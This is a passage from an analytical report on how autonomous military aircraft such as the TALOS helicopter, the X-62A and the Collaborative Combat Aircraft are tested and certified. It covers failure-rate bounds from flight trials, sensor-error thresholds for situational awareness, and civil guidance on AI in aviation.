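To pass the first phase, the software had to make at least 25 landings without the safety pilot aborting an approach because the software had broken a requirement. Costello calls 25 a nominal value that he selected for the research, and the flights' results already existed when he selected it.

| Flight | Size, obstacles and slope | Zone blocked during the approach | Landings | Approaches aborted |
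|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2017 | Pass | Pass | 7 | 0 |
| 12 December 2017 | Pass | Pass | 6 | 0 |
| 13 December 2017 | Pass | Pass | 5 | 0 |
| 22 January 2018 | Pass | Pass | 3 | 0 |
| 23 January 2018 | Pass | Not tested | 7 | 0 |
| 24 January 2018 | Pass | Pass | 5 | 0 |

For the obstacle test, the team placed hard plastic equipment cases at known positions in the landing area. The safety pilot checked the chosen spot during the flight, and analysts checked it again afterwards. To test a blocked zone, the team waited until the helicopter was on its approach and drove a golf cart into its path. TALOS detected the cart, broke off the approach and flew the escape route back to its holding point. Costello and colleagues do not report how many times the team drove the cart or how close the helicopter was. A person or a deer would give the lidar a smaller target than the cart did.

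The pilot and the test team noted four deficiencies. The Navy rates a deficiency Part 1 if it can cause a mishap or prevent the mission, Part 2 if a person has to work around it, and Part 3 if it is a nuisance.

| What happened | Rating | Recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| TALOS took the first acceptable spot it found; one was too close to a road and another too close to people, so the pilot chose better ones | Part 2 | Compare the acceptable spots and pick the best |
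| The helicopter strayed from its planned escape route | Part 2 | A better model of how the helicopter performs |
| As the cargo load changed, the two skids did not touch down together | Part 3 | Sense the centre of gravity |
| In a 14-knot wind gusting to 19, hovering and landing were safe but inconsistent | Part 3 | Better handling of gusts |

With 33 landings and no Part 1 deficiency, Costello recommended that the system proceed to operational test.

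### Fifteen flights in the desert

The demonstrations impressed senior Marine officers, who asked for the helicopter to join a large exercise at Twentynine Palms in the spring of 2018. The first five flights were preparation, and the other ten supported the exercise. Marines picked the landing zones, and nobody cleared the brush. The standard also changed to whether the safety pilot, as a qualified commander, agreed with the software's choices.

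| Condition | What TALOS did | What the pilot thought or did |
|---|---|---|
| Brush, from tumbleweed to shoulder-high bushes (29 April) | Rejected two of four zones | Thought the UH-1 could land, with judgment and close crew coordination |
| Sandbags that Marines had laid out to mark the landing spot on a dirt runway (14 May) | Treated the markers as an obstruction and chose another spot | Took over and landed where the Marines wanted, so that the helicopter could refuel |
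| Dust that hid the ground completely (15 May) | Landed | Agreed with the landing |
| Foliage where Marines needed water (late May) | Had difficulty finding an acceptable spot | Took over, landed and delivered the water |

The dust result was a success, because Aurora had feared that the lidar would mistake dust for an obstacle. On 8 May the system completed its first full delivery to Marines in the field. Costello and colleagues count 46 autonomous landings in this phase, but the rows of their table add up to 47. The flight that delivered water is missing from the table, unless it is the one listed for 22 May, on which the pilot disagreed with the software's assessment of size and obstructions.

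Costello concluded that the system was neither effective nor suitable for the mission and that NAVAIR would not clear it. Naval officers who qualify helicopter commanders agreed unanimously that it could not make the decisions they entrust to pilots. The system was a technology demonstrator that nobody intended to field, and NAVAIR did not reject an actual application to clear it.

At both bases, the software stayed away from objects above a certain height, which led it to pass at Quantico and fail in the desert. The equipment cases showed that TALOS detected objects. To find out whether it could tell a hazard from a marker or a tumbleweed, the testers would also have needed to put harmless objects and small dangerous ones in the zone, since Costello and colleagues point out that a thin bush may be acceptable where a small rock is not.

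### What the score sheet missed

The most dangerous events happened during the phase that the system passed. On 12 December 2017 the helicopter took off from a mock forward base at Quantico, and the software misjudged the height of trees ahead. The safety pilot took over, flew past them and handed control back. On 23 January 2018 the planned route after take-off ran through trees, and the safety pilot had to take over again. Costello writes that the second event would have led to a mishap without him.

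The table shows perfect scores for both flights because it covers only the landings. The journal paper does not mention the trees and reports no safety-of-flight issues in this phase.

The lidar had detected the trees quickly, but TALOS needed several seconds to add them to its height map and plan a way round. The problem was worst when the helicopter turned in the hover towards its departure heading, because the trees were at first outside the lidar's view. The team added a delay on take-off and did not see the problem again. However, all but one of the later flights took place at Twentynine Palms, where Costello describes no vegetation taller than a shoulder-high bush, so those flights did little to test the fix.

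In the desert, by contrast, Costello thought none of the software's decisions would have been unsafe. So a certifier who read only the two verdicts would learn that the software lacked judgment about landing zones, but not that it had nearly flown into trees.

### How much a run of clean landings proves

The calculation for clean simulation runs also applies to test landings, provided that the software is equally likely to fail on every landing and that the landings are independent. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is

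1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true probability of failure were above the bound, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 17, the number of events in a naval pilot's training for unprepared zones | 16% |
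| 25, Costello's pass mark | 11% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 33, the landings at Quantico | 9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

The bound is an upper limit on the software's failure rate, not an estimate of it, and TALOS might have landed safely at Quantico for years. But 33 landings cannot rule out one failure in every 12, a rate that would be intolerable with passengers on board. At ten landings a day, completing 300,000 would take 82 years. NAVAIR's strictest target for unmanned aircraft is one loss in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that through flight testing alone would similarly take about 300,000 hours without a loss.

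If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 470,000 trials to support the same claim. The prospect of extra trials gives everyone involved a reason to explain the failure away, for instance by blaming a badly chosen test site. The team should therefore define what counts as a failure before the first flight.

The upper bound on the failure rate in the Quantico flights depends heavily on what counts as a failure. If a failure is a landing that breaks a requirement, there were none in 33 landings, and the bound is 9%. The bound rises to 73% if a failure is a flight on which the pilot had to take over near trees, which happened on two of six flights. The second figure is the more useful warning, even though it describes the software before the fix and the rate per take-off would be lower, since each of those flights included several take-offs.

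The landings are also probably not independent. If the helicopter lands seven times in one afternoon in similar fields, the later landings add less information than the first. A certifier would learn much more from seven landings in seven unfamiliar places.

### Trials that resemble the operation

As with simulated runs, the bound applies only to the mixture of conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of supply requests come from open ground and 30% from brushy ground. TALOS always succeeds in the open but rejects half of the brushy zones that a pilot would accept. It then fails on

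0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

or 15% of requests. A team that tested only in the open could fly 300 perfect missions, calculate a bound of 1%, and be wrong by a factor of 15.

Testers can fly difficult conditions more often than they occur in service, measure the failure rate in each, and weight the rates by how common the conditions are. This is usually better than copying the operational mixture, because rare conditions would otherwise turn up too seldom to learn much about. But thirty landings without a failure in a given condition still leave the upper bound on its failure rate at 10%, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Six yes-or-no conditions, such as dust, brush and darkness, make 64 combinations, which require 1,920 landings at thirty each.

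A team therefore has to choose what to test. Naval testers normally use simulation to identify points at the edges of the planned envelope, then test those. This works when the edges are numerical limits, such as a maximum wind speed, but sandbags did not correspond to any such limit. A Marine who had marked a landing zone, or a pilot who had landed at one, could have suggested testing with them.

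### What simulation and earlier evidence can add

Nobody flies 300,000 test landings, so a clearance has to rely partly on other evidence. A simple way to combine that evidence with n clean test flights is to count it as m additional clean flights, which makes the bound roughly 3/(n + m).

Suppose a team has 33 clean landings and 10,000 clean simulated ones. If it counts 100 simulated landings as equal to one real landing, m is 100 and the bound is 3/133, or 2.3%. At 1,000 simulated landings to one real landing, the bound is 7%, and at ten to one it is 0.3%. The bound therefore depends on the ratio chosen, and the team cannot find the right ratio by running more simulations.

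Comparing the simulator with known failures would help to set the exchange rate. For example, the team could replay the take-offs near the trees. If the simulated helicopter updates its map instantly and flies around the trees, the simulator leaves out the delay that caused the problem. Its results should then get no credit for take-offs, though they might still get credit for wind. The exchange rate can therefore differ between functions, and it is zero for situations the simulator does not contain.

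Commanding officers accept 17 training events for naval pilots, despite the 16% bound, partly because they know how thousands of earlier pilots performed after similar training. Flights of many related software versions could provide a similar record, but a certifier would have to show that the new version fails in similar ways to the old ones.

### Test points when no test pilot is flying

A conventional test point, such as a level acceleration to a set speed, tells the pilot what to do. When the software decides what to do, testers can set up only the situation, and they have to decide beforehand which responses are acceptable. A test point for the golf cart, with invented figures, might specify:

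- the situation: the cart enters from the left at 10 mph when the helicopter is 100 m from touchdown;
- the state of the sensors, including any that the team has deliberately degraded;
- the acceptable responses: fly the escape route, or move to another clear spot at least 20 m from the cart;
- the data to save, including the software's map of the zone at each moment;
- the distance at which somebody stops the test.

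The testers must also find another way to detect what a pilot aboard would see. The safety pilot noticed the trees, which were not part of any test point, because he was looking out of the window. Without him, engineers would have had to compare the software's map with an independent survey of the site after each flight.

Who may stop the test depends partly on who can see the danger in time. On the Aurora flights, the safety pilot took the controls. In military flight testing, anyone on the team can usually call a halt by radio, but if the cockpit is empty, a command must then reach the aircraft. A remote operator can send one over the data link. On a test range, a range safety officer may also have the power to end the flight, which usually means losing the aircraft.

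Neither would necessarily have prevented a collision with the trees. The problem lasted only a few seconds, and the software's map did not yet show the trees, so an operator relying on it would have seen a clear route. The operator would need a separate view, for example from a camera or a chase aircraft, and written authority to stop the test without consulting anyone. A safer plan is to fly the first tests where a mistake is harmless. For the invented surveillance aircraft, the team could draw an artificial border over open water inside a test range and have a crewed jet play the foreign fighter. If the aircraft crossed the line, it would fail the test without causing an international incident.

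Each intervention also cuts the experiment short before anyone sees what the software would have done next, so the record should give the reason for it. On 12 December the safety pilot took over once because of the trees, and once to park the helicopter closer to senior Marine officers who were waiting to see it. The first takeover is evidence about safety and the second about whether the software interprets its task correctly, so listing both simply as "interventions" would mix two kinds of evidence.

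### The X-62A

Newer aircraft have gone well beyond landing, but there is much less public evidence about them. In April 2026, AI flew the Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, through 27 intercepts of a crewed jet. The X-62A has two seats and carries safety pilots who can disengage the AI. The software controlled the aircraft's manoeuvres against another moving aircraft, which is harder than holding a course. Even if all 27 intercepts went perfectly, the upper bound on the failure rate for intercepts of that kind would be about 11%. The count comes from Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, and does not include how often a safety pilot stepped in.

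It is also unclear which flights count as trials of the same software. An earlier series on the same aircraft included the first AI dogfights against a crewed F-16, in 2023. DARPA said that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights in that series. Changing software quickly is sensible in research, but it meant that the 21 flights tested more than one version of the program, so a certifier could not put n = 21 into the formula.

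### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A began flight testing in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026).

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026 after taking off from a company-owned airport in the Californian desert. Nobody was hurt. That day, General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) said it was too early to speculate about the cause and announced a pause in flight testing. In May, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) confirmed that the aircraft was a total loss and attributed the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity.

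Defense One (2026) reported that the Air Force and the company investigated the crash together and that flights resumed on 20 May after a software fix. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president attributed the fault to a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. By the naval definitions, this was a failure of automation. The crash gives a certifier little evidence of how well the aircraft chooses what to do, but it shows that a fault in a basic function can destroy the aircraft before it has any such choice to make.

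It also casts doubt on how far a deficiency rating carries over from one aircraft to another. Costello rated the UH-1's inability to sense its centre of gravity as a nuisance because the result was an untidy landing with a pilot on board, but General Atomics lost an aircraft because of an error about its centre of gravity.

Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force said the response to the crash validated an approach of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense. The argument has some merit, because losing an empty prototype over a desert is far better than discovering the fault in service. But whether the risk was worth taking depends on whether ground tests or simulation could have caught the miscalculation. Neither the Air Force nor General Atomics appears to have published an investigation report that would settle this.

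Weapon tests followed. The Air Force announced in July that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target, in DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). The team had worked up to the shot in stages:

1. The aircraft carried inert weapons, so that engineers could check its handling.
2. The team tested the data link between aircraft and weapon, and confirmed in a simulated environment that the aircraft carried out the operator's commands precisely.
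3. The aircraft released a missile, and engineers compared the results with their models.

Military personnel, government civilians and contractors worked on the test. According to the Air Force, a human operator has command of the aircraft at all times and alone decides whether to release a weapon. General Dale White, who manages the programme for the Pentagon, said that the aircraft could "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The software thus carries out the steps after a person has decided. The statement does not specify which other choices the software made during the flight.

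The YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 from its internal bay in November, according to *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026). It too fired at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026).

Anduril described the July shot on social media as an end-to-end strike beyond line of sight against a simulated target, while an Air Force spokesperson told Military Times that the missile was inert. A shot like that can show that the aircraft carries the weapon, responds to the command and releases the missile safely, but not that the missile would have destroyed a real aircraft or that the software would have handled a target that did something unexpected. The Air Force had already committed to buying both aircraft when it awarded the first production contracts in June, before either had fired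 a missile.

| | AACUS/TALOS | X-62A | Collaborative Combat Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Chose a landing spot, approached, landed or broke off | Flew intercepts of a crewed jet | Flew the aircraft and carried out the steps of a weapon release |
| Who could intervene | A safety pilot on board | Safety pilots on board | A remote human operator |
| Known failures | Trees, brush, sandbags | None reported for the April 2026 flights | One crash, which the company attributed to the autopilot |
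| Main public evidence | A dissertation and a peer-reviewed paper, one of whose authors works for the maker | Company and service announcements | Company and service announcements, with press interviews |
| Landings, intercepts or shots | 79 landings by the papers' count | 27 intercepts, by the maker's count | Two missile shots; no total for flights |
| Interventions | Described individually, but not fully counted | Not published | Not published |

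No independent operational test report on the X-62A's AI or on either combat aircraft appears to be public. The announcements omit how many times the software attempted each task and how often a person had to step in, so an outsider cannot calculate even the simple bound from them. The programme offices presumably hold these figures, and a certifier could ask for them.

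## Deciding whether the sensors show enough to act on

On 12 December 2017, software nearly flew Aurora's helicopter into trees during take-off at Quantico. Its rule was sensible, to plan a route clear of every obstacle on its map, but the map was wrong. The next day, the helicopter passed the same spot at a safe height because its map was accurate. Aurora thought the most likely cause of the near miss was that engineers had designed the system for experiments with individual modules and not for the performance of the whole. Costello uses the two take-offs as his example of how poor situational awareness could cause a mishap in an autonomous aircraft.

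Situational awareness means an accurate picture of the surroundings, what they mean and what will happen next. Researchers measure a pilot's awareness by freezing a simulator and asking questions, or by asking after the flight. Neither method can warn a pilot in the air that the picture has become poor. A pilot who starts to doubt the picture can check another instrument or call another aircraft. Software will do this only if somebody has programmed a test for when the picture is poor, and that test needs a numerical threshold. A contract that requires "adequate situational awareness" doesn't set a threshold that the designer can build to or the certifier can check.

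### How pilots' opinions became a design standard

Aircraft designers once had the same difficulty with handling. In the 1920s and 1930s pilots could tell that an aircraft handled badly, but engineers doubted that anyone could write an objective standard for a matter of opinion. The first specifications appeared in the 1940s. One of them limited the stick-force gradient, which is how much harder the pilot must push or pull the stick for a given change in the aircraft's motion.

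The Cooper-Harper scale, which George Cooper and Robert Harper published in its final form in 1969, made test pilots' opinions of aircraft comparable. A pilot flies a defined task and then answers a fixed series of questions, such as whether the aircraft is controllable and whether the pilot can get adequate performance from it with a tolerable workload. The answers lead to a rating from 1 to 10.

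| Rating | Level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1 | Satisfactory |
| 4–6 | 2 | The aircraft performs adequately, but its handling needs improvement |
| 7–9 | 3 | The pilot needs maximum effort, and control may be in doubt |
| 10 | 4 | Uncontrollable |

Engineers then compared the pilots' ratings with measurements of the aircraft. The American military specification MIL-F-8785C contains charts that relate an aircraft's short-period motion, the quick nodding of its nose after a disturbance, to the level pilots are likely to give it. A designer can therefore aim for a measured value without asking a pilot about every version of a design.

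The Navy adapted the scale so that pilots could rate their confidence in an automatic carrier landing system, which needs a rating of 3 or better to be certified. Aurora's test team used the same scale and gave the two take-offs near the trees a 5 and a 6. Those ratings show how much the pilot trusted the system, but not how accurate the map should have been or how quickly the software should have updated it. For situational awareness, nobody had yet taken the second step of linking pilots' opinions to a measurement.

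### A threat at 20 and 10 miles

In *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification*, Costello and Xu (2021) attempted that step in AFSIM, a simulator managed by the Air Force Research Laboratory. They invented an unmanned aircraft, the Bucket Fighter, that watches the ground for friendly troops and cannot defend itself. It must withdraw temporarily (retrograde) when a threat comes within 20 nautical miles, and leave for good (scram) at 10. Leaving too early deprives the troops of support, and leaving too late lets the threat attack.

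The threat starts 60 miles from the Bucket Fighter, at the same altitude, and flies straight toward it at 300 knots. An infrared sensor and a radar each measure the threat's azimuth (direction), elevation and range. The software combines these measurements with earlier ones into a single estimate of the threat's position, called the fused track.

Costello and Xu gave each of the six measurements a random error with a standard deviation of 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for the angles and nautical miles for the ranges. Three levels of six errors make 3^6 = 729 combinations, and they ran each one once. They recorded how far the fused track was from the threat's true position when the threat reached 20 and 10 miles. They then used regression to find the weighted sum of the six errors that best fitted the results, in metres:

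Y20 = −528.34 + 57.43 IA + 54.11 IE + 4.65 IR + 54.65 RA + 61.38 RE − 10.21 RR

Y10 = −441.69 + 49.67 IA + 46.85 IE − 4.61 IR + 47.58 RA + 53.09 RE − 15.64 RR

The first letter of each symbol stands for infrared or radar, and the second for azimuth, elevation or range. Each equation accounts for about 82% of the variation between runs (adjusted R² of 0.822 and 0.818).

To check the equations, Costello and Xu made 25 more runs with randomly chosen errors. On average, the predictions differed from the simulated results by 6.2% at 20 miles and 9.3% at 10 miles. The largest differences were 20% at 20 miles and 30% at 10 miles.

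Four senior naval officers who had dealt with such withdrawals helped set the limits. The picture would be good enough to act on if the fused track was within 800 m of the true position at 20 miles and within 400 m at 10 miles. Costello and Xu reduced these limits to 727 m and 363 m to allow for a prediction that was 10% too low. The software may therefore make the first decision if Y20 is below 727, and the second if Y10 is below 363.

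One of the 25 check runs shows how this works. The infrared sensor had errors of 4° in azimuth, 5° in elevation and 4 miles in range, and the radar had errors of 6°, 4° and 5 miles. At 10 miles the equation gives

−441.69 + 198.68 + 234.25 − 18.44 + 285.48 + 212.36 − 78.20 ≈ 392 m

This is above 363 m, so the rule rejects the picture. In the simulation the track was actually 339 m off, which the officers would have accepted.

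### How good the rule is

At 10 miles, the track was within 400 m of the true position in 15 of the 25 check runs. The rule accepted eight of these runs and rejected seven. It also rejected all ten runs in which the track was too far off. The rule is therefore cautious, and would stop the software from using nearly half of the adequate tracks. But only ten bad tracks were tested, and by the formula for trials without a failure, the rule could still accept up to 26% of such tracks.

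The 10% allowance also doesn't cover the worst case. In one of the 729 original runs, the equation gives an error of 656 m at 10 miles, but the simulated error was 766 m, or 17% more. Both figures are far above the limit, so the verdict would still have been right, but an underestimate of that size nearer the limit could lead to a bad picture being accepted.

The check at 20 miles also appears to contain an arithmetic error. The published predictions are 6 to 21 m lower than the printed equation gives. Adding 4.65 to the infrared range error, instead of multiplying by it, reproduces the published values. Multiplying, as the equation requires, raises the average difference from 6.2% to about 7.5% and changes one of the 25 verdicts from accept to reject. The effect is small, but a certifier should recalculate a table like this before relying on it.

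A larger problem is the minus sign in front of the radar's range error, which means that a less accurate radar lowers the prediction. If the range error in the worked case grows from 5 miles to 7, the prediction falls from 392 m to 361 m, and the rule now accepts the picture. Yet a less accurate range would not reassure a pilot who had to decide whether a fighter was 10 miles away.

The choice of measure may explain part of this. Costello and Xu measured the straight-line distance between the track and the threat, but both decisions depend only on range. If the track is 400 m to one side of a threat 10 miles away, the calculated range is wrong by about 4 m. If the track is 400 m too far away, the range is wrong by 400 m and, at the threat's speed, the aircraft leaves about 2.6 seconds late. Both errors count equally in the measure, and the angles, which mostly shift the track sideways, have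 the largest effect in the equations.

For a decision about range, the Navy could also add a margin for error. An aircraft that may misjudge the range by 400 m can leave at 10.3 miles instead of 10. The troops would lose a few seconds of support, but the margin would be easier to certify than an equation with six inputs.

### One scenario and one simulator

The simulator used the same sequence of random draws in every run. If it drew 0.73 standard deviations at a given moment in one run, it drew 0.73 at that moment in all the others. This made the runs repeatable, but it also means the equations reflect only one sequence of draws. A range error in one sensor may always have cancelled part of an error in the other, which could also have produced the odd minus signs.

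Two later studies tested this. *Refining autonomous vehicle situational awareness due to varying sensor error* (2024) used a larger data set in which the errors varied randomly. The sensor errors still had a statistically significant effect on the track, but the resulting equations could not establish enough situational awareness for sound decisions. In *Using Sensor Errors to Define Autonomous System Situational Awareness*, Costello, Jaramillo Cienfuegos and Xu (2024) simulated each of the 729 combinations 2,000 times and again derived limits, with both linear and non-linear models.

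The results may be compatible, because many repetitions can give a good estimate of the average error for a combination even if individual flights scatter widely around it. A certifier needs to know about the scatter. If the average error is 300 m but one flight in ten exceeds 400 m, the aircraft will act on an unacceptable picture in those flights. A limit on the 99th percentile would suit a clearance better than a limit on the average.

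Costello and colleagues also assume that all the sensor errors are known. If a damaged antenna increases a radar's elevation error from 3° to 7° in flight, the aircraft would have to estimate the new error, for example from built-in tests or from growing disagreement between the radar and the infrared sensor. A certifier would need evidence that these estimates are reliable before using any equation that depends on them.

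The scenario is also easy. The threat flies straight at a constant speed, which suits software that predicts a track from past movement. Both sensors cover every direction and never lose the target. The simulation leaves out processing delays like the one near the trees, which a test of the laser's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

Costello and Xu call for repeated runs with random draws and for flight tests on a mature system. Civil work has a similar gap. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, notes that studies validating collision avoidance systems have relied on large sets of simulated encounters but considered sensor errors only to a limited extent.

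A certifier should therefore not apply the limits of 800 m and 400 m to another aircraft. The procedure is more useful than the figures. The certifier chooses one decision, asks experienced officers how large an error would make it unsound, and finds out which measurable sensor faults produce an error that large.

### Perception software trained on data

The sensors in the simulation report numbers with a known spread. Many aircraft will also need a neural network to interpret a camera or laser image, for example to decide whether an object in a landing zone is a tumbleweed or a rock. Developers train the network on thousands of labelled images, using a program that adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers match the labels closely enough.

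The links that DO-178C requires between requirements and code show little about such a network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds, and the same code can recognise bushes or aircraft. The difference lies in the weights, and nobody can point to the ones that carry out the requirement "reject any rock taller than 11 inches". Checking which lines of code the tests have run also helps little, because a single image may run nearly all of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis from the engineering society SAE International, explains why existing standards cannot be used reliably for AI in safety-critical systems.

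Much of the evidence therefore has to come from the data. The developer starts with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which the software is meant to work. For a landing-zone detector, it might cover:

- height above the ground, from 50 to 400 ft;
- the sun at least 10° above the horizon;
- visibility of at least 1 mile;
- grass, sand and desert brush, but not snow;
- a lens free of ice and dirt.

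The developer then has to show that the training images cover this domain, and to test the network on images that were not used in training. The developer should report the results for each kind of condition. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 test images show grass and 100 show desert brush, and that the network is right on 99.5% of the grass images and 60% of the desert ones. Its overall score of 99.1% could falsely reassure a commander about to send it to Twentynine Palms, which is in the desert.

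Several images of the same object provide less evidence than they seem to. Successive images show the same bush in the same light, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. If the network misses 1% of bushes, the chance that it misses the same bush in three successive images could be close to 1%, rather than the one in a million it would be if the errors were independent.

The clearance envelope should lie inside the operational design domain. The aircraft can check some of the domain's boundaries in flight, such as its height and the angle of the sun, but it cannot easily check whether a bush belongs to a species missing from the training images. A network normally produces an output even when the plant is unfamiliar, and may attach a high confidence score to it. The designer therefore needs another way to detect unfamiliar scenes, such as a second kind of sensor or a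 monitor that compares each image with the training data.

### Civil guidance in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed regulatory guidance, in a series of non-binding concept papers. The second issue appeared on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Under this guidance, developers should define the operational design domain, control the quality of the data and verify the trained network. They should verify the network again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can change its outputs. They should also consider what users need to understand, and reduce any remaining risk by other means.

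That issue covers Level 1, in which the AI assists a person, and Level 2, in which the two work as a team. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a June 2026 concept paper adds Level 3, in which the AI acts largely by itself. The paper also adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. Level 3 would probably cover software that chooses a landing site without an operator, so it is the part of the guidance closest to the Navy's problem, but it has been tried the least.

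EASA has begun to turn this work into rules. EASA explains that its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says the requirements are not tied to any particular technology and cover subjects including transparency, human oversight and safety over the whole life of the system. Comments closed in March 2026. Ryan reported that in September EASA had not yet published its responses and a second proposal was still to follow.

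SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation electronics, are preparing a standard for systems that contain machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their joint committee, formed in 2019, was aiming in August 2025 to publish the standard in June 2026, according to their presentation at an FAA technical meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, the working group's page on EUROCAE's site, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. The committee is covering reinforcement learning in a separate report, due in June 2027.

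The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes software that has finished learning from software that continues to learn in service. The FAA does not appear to have accepted any standard for trained software since then. If it accepts ARP6983, it will probably follow its usual procedure, which is to recognise a standard as one way to meet its rules and leave manufacturers free to propose others. It did this in November 2026 with an updated ASTM standard for 65 sections of its rules for small aeroplanes, as AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reported.

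| Guidance | Status in late 2026 | Use to a naval certifier |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept papers | Published and not binding; the June 2026 paper adds Level 3 | A list of evidence to ask for |
| EASA rulemaking | First proposal under review, second to follow | Wording for requirements, once settled |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | A development process to write into contracts |
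| FAA | Roadmap published, no accepted standard apparent | Little so far |

### What the Navy could adopt

None of this binds the Navy, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and NAVAIR issues its own clearances. But NAVAIR could adopt several of the civil practices without waiting for the final texts. It could write the operational design domain into the limits of an interim flight clearance, next to the limits on speed and altitude. It could also require error rates for each condition, measured on the aircraft's own computer.

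It could also collect its own test images and keep them from the contractor. A developer who sees the test images can adjust the network until it passes, even without meaning to, and the score then overstates how well the network will do on other images. Naval crews already fly over the places where the software would operate, so they could gather the images on ordinary training flights.

The civil provisions on human oversight are harder to adopt because they can rely on a person who understands the AI's output and can act on it. An aircraft that has lost its data link has no such person, so its clearance would have to state what the software does when the sensors show too little to act on. Leaving early would be a reasonable default for the Bucket Fighter, but a helicopter low on fuel over unfamiliar ground may have no equally safe choice.

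### Hostile deception

The measurement errors Costello and Xu consider are random and equally likely to be too high or too low, so averaging more measurements reduces them. If a radar's range error has a standard deviation of 5 miles, the average of 100 independent measurements has a standard deviation of about 5 / √100 = 0.5 miles. But an opponent's jammer can delay the radar's echo so that a fighter appears 2 miles further away in every measurement, and averaging does not reduce that error. The Bucket Fighter would then leave when the threat was 8 miles away instead of 10, which at 300 knots is 24 seconds late.

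The rule for an adequate picture would not catch this, because the jammer need not make the radar's measurements more scattered. Comparing them with the infrared sensor's measurements might catch it. However, real infrared sensors usually measure direction much better than range, so the comparison would be weakest for range, where it matters most.

Trained networks can be deceived in other ways. Researchers have made image classifiers misread road signs by putting a few stickers on the signs. An opponent may not need to understand the network. Aurora's software rejected any spot with an object 11 inches high, so somebody who knew this could have made it reject a landing zone by placing a few empty boxes there.

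Civil guidance gives limited help here because hazards such as weather and birds do not adapt to exploit weaknesses in an aircraft's software, as an opponent can. EUROCAE's working group is preparing a report on information security for AI in aviation, but it was also still a draft in October. A naval certifier could ask for tests in which a team that knows the software tries to fool it with decoys, jamming and altered objects. The results would show which tricks work and how much effort they take. The certifier could not use them to estimate a failure rate in service, because an opponent who finds a trick that works will keep using it.

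## The evidence file and the signature

Before signing a clearance, a naval official must judge whether the proofs, simulations, flight tests and sensor data are enough together. In June 2021, certifiers from several American agencies agreed on an outline of the case for certifying one autonomous task, in-flight refuelling. They still lacked standards for the evidence. The rules for accepting risk also do not settle who is accountable for an error.

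### What the certifiers agreed in 2021

*A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) describes a two-day online summit on autonomous systems in naval aviation. Airworthiness officials from the Navy, the Air Force, the Army, NASA and the FAA attended. Other participants came from Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Aurora Flight Sciences, Purdue University, the University of Maryland and the US Naval Academy. The AI working group of the National Airworthiness Council, which is seeking agreement across the Defense Department on new guidance, later endorsed the results.

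Government officials usually discuss such matters with one company at a time. To let competitors talk openly, the summit considered a generic unmanned aircraft instead of any company's product. The aircraft had to refuel from a tanker with no person in or on the loop, using a neural network to find the drogue at the end of the hose. The attendees agreed on a strategy much like the one Costello and Xu proposed. The aircraft may act on the network's output only inside the "corridor of autonomy", and a deterministic monitor keeps it there and enforces a keep-out zone around the tanker.

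Costello and Adams also advise developers to use existing safety and software standards as far as possible, adapt EASA's guidance for the learned parts, and stop the network from learning in service until they have confidence in it. They recommend human supervision as an extra safeguard.

The advice on supervision is hard to reconcile with the summit's assumption that nobody would be in or on the loop. If a supervisor catches some of the network's errors during testing, the results reflect the combined performance of the aircraft and the supervisor. A certifier deciding whether to clear the aircraft to operate unsupervised would need to know how often it would have failed without that help.

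The summit also showed that the services' shared handbook of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, covers software, system safety and flight controls but has no criteria specific to autonomy. Certifiers also need a means of compliance for each criterion, which is an accepted way to show that an aircraft meets it. For a wing, that might be loading it until it breaks. For the neural network, nobody had agreed how often it may misjudge the drogue's position or which tests would show that it does so rarely enough. Costello and Adams recommended that the working group write both the autonomy criteria and the means of compliance, and argued that the government should do this before asking industry to build such systems. If the group has since finished them, it doesn't appear to have published them.

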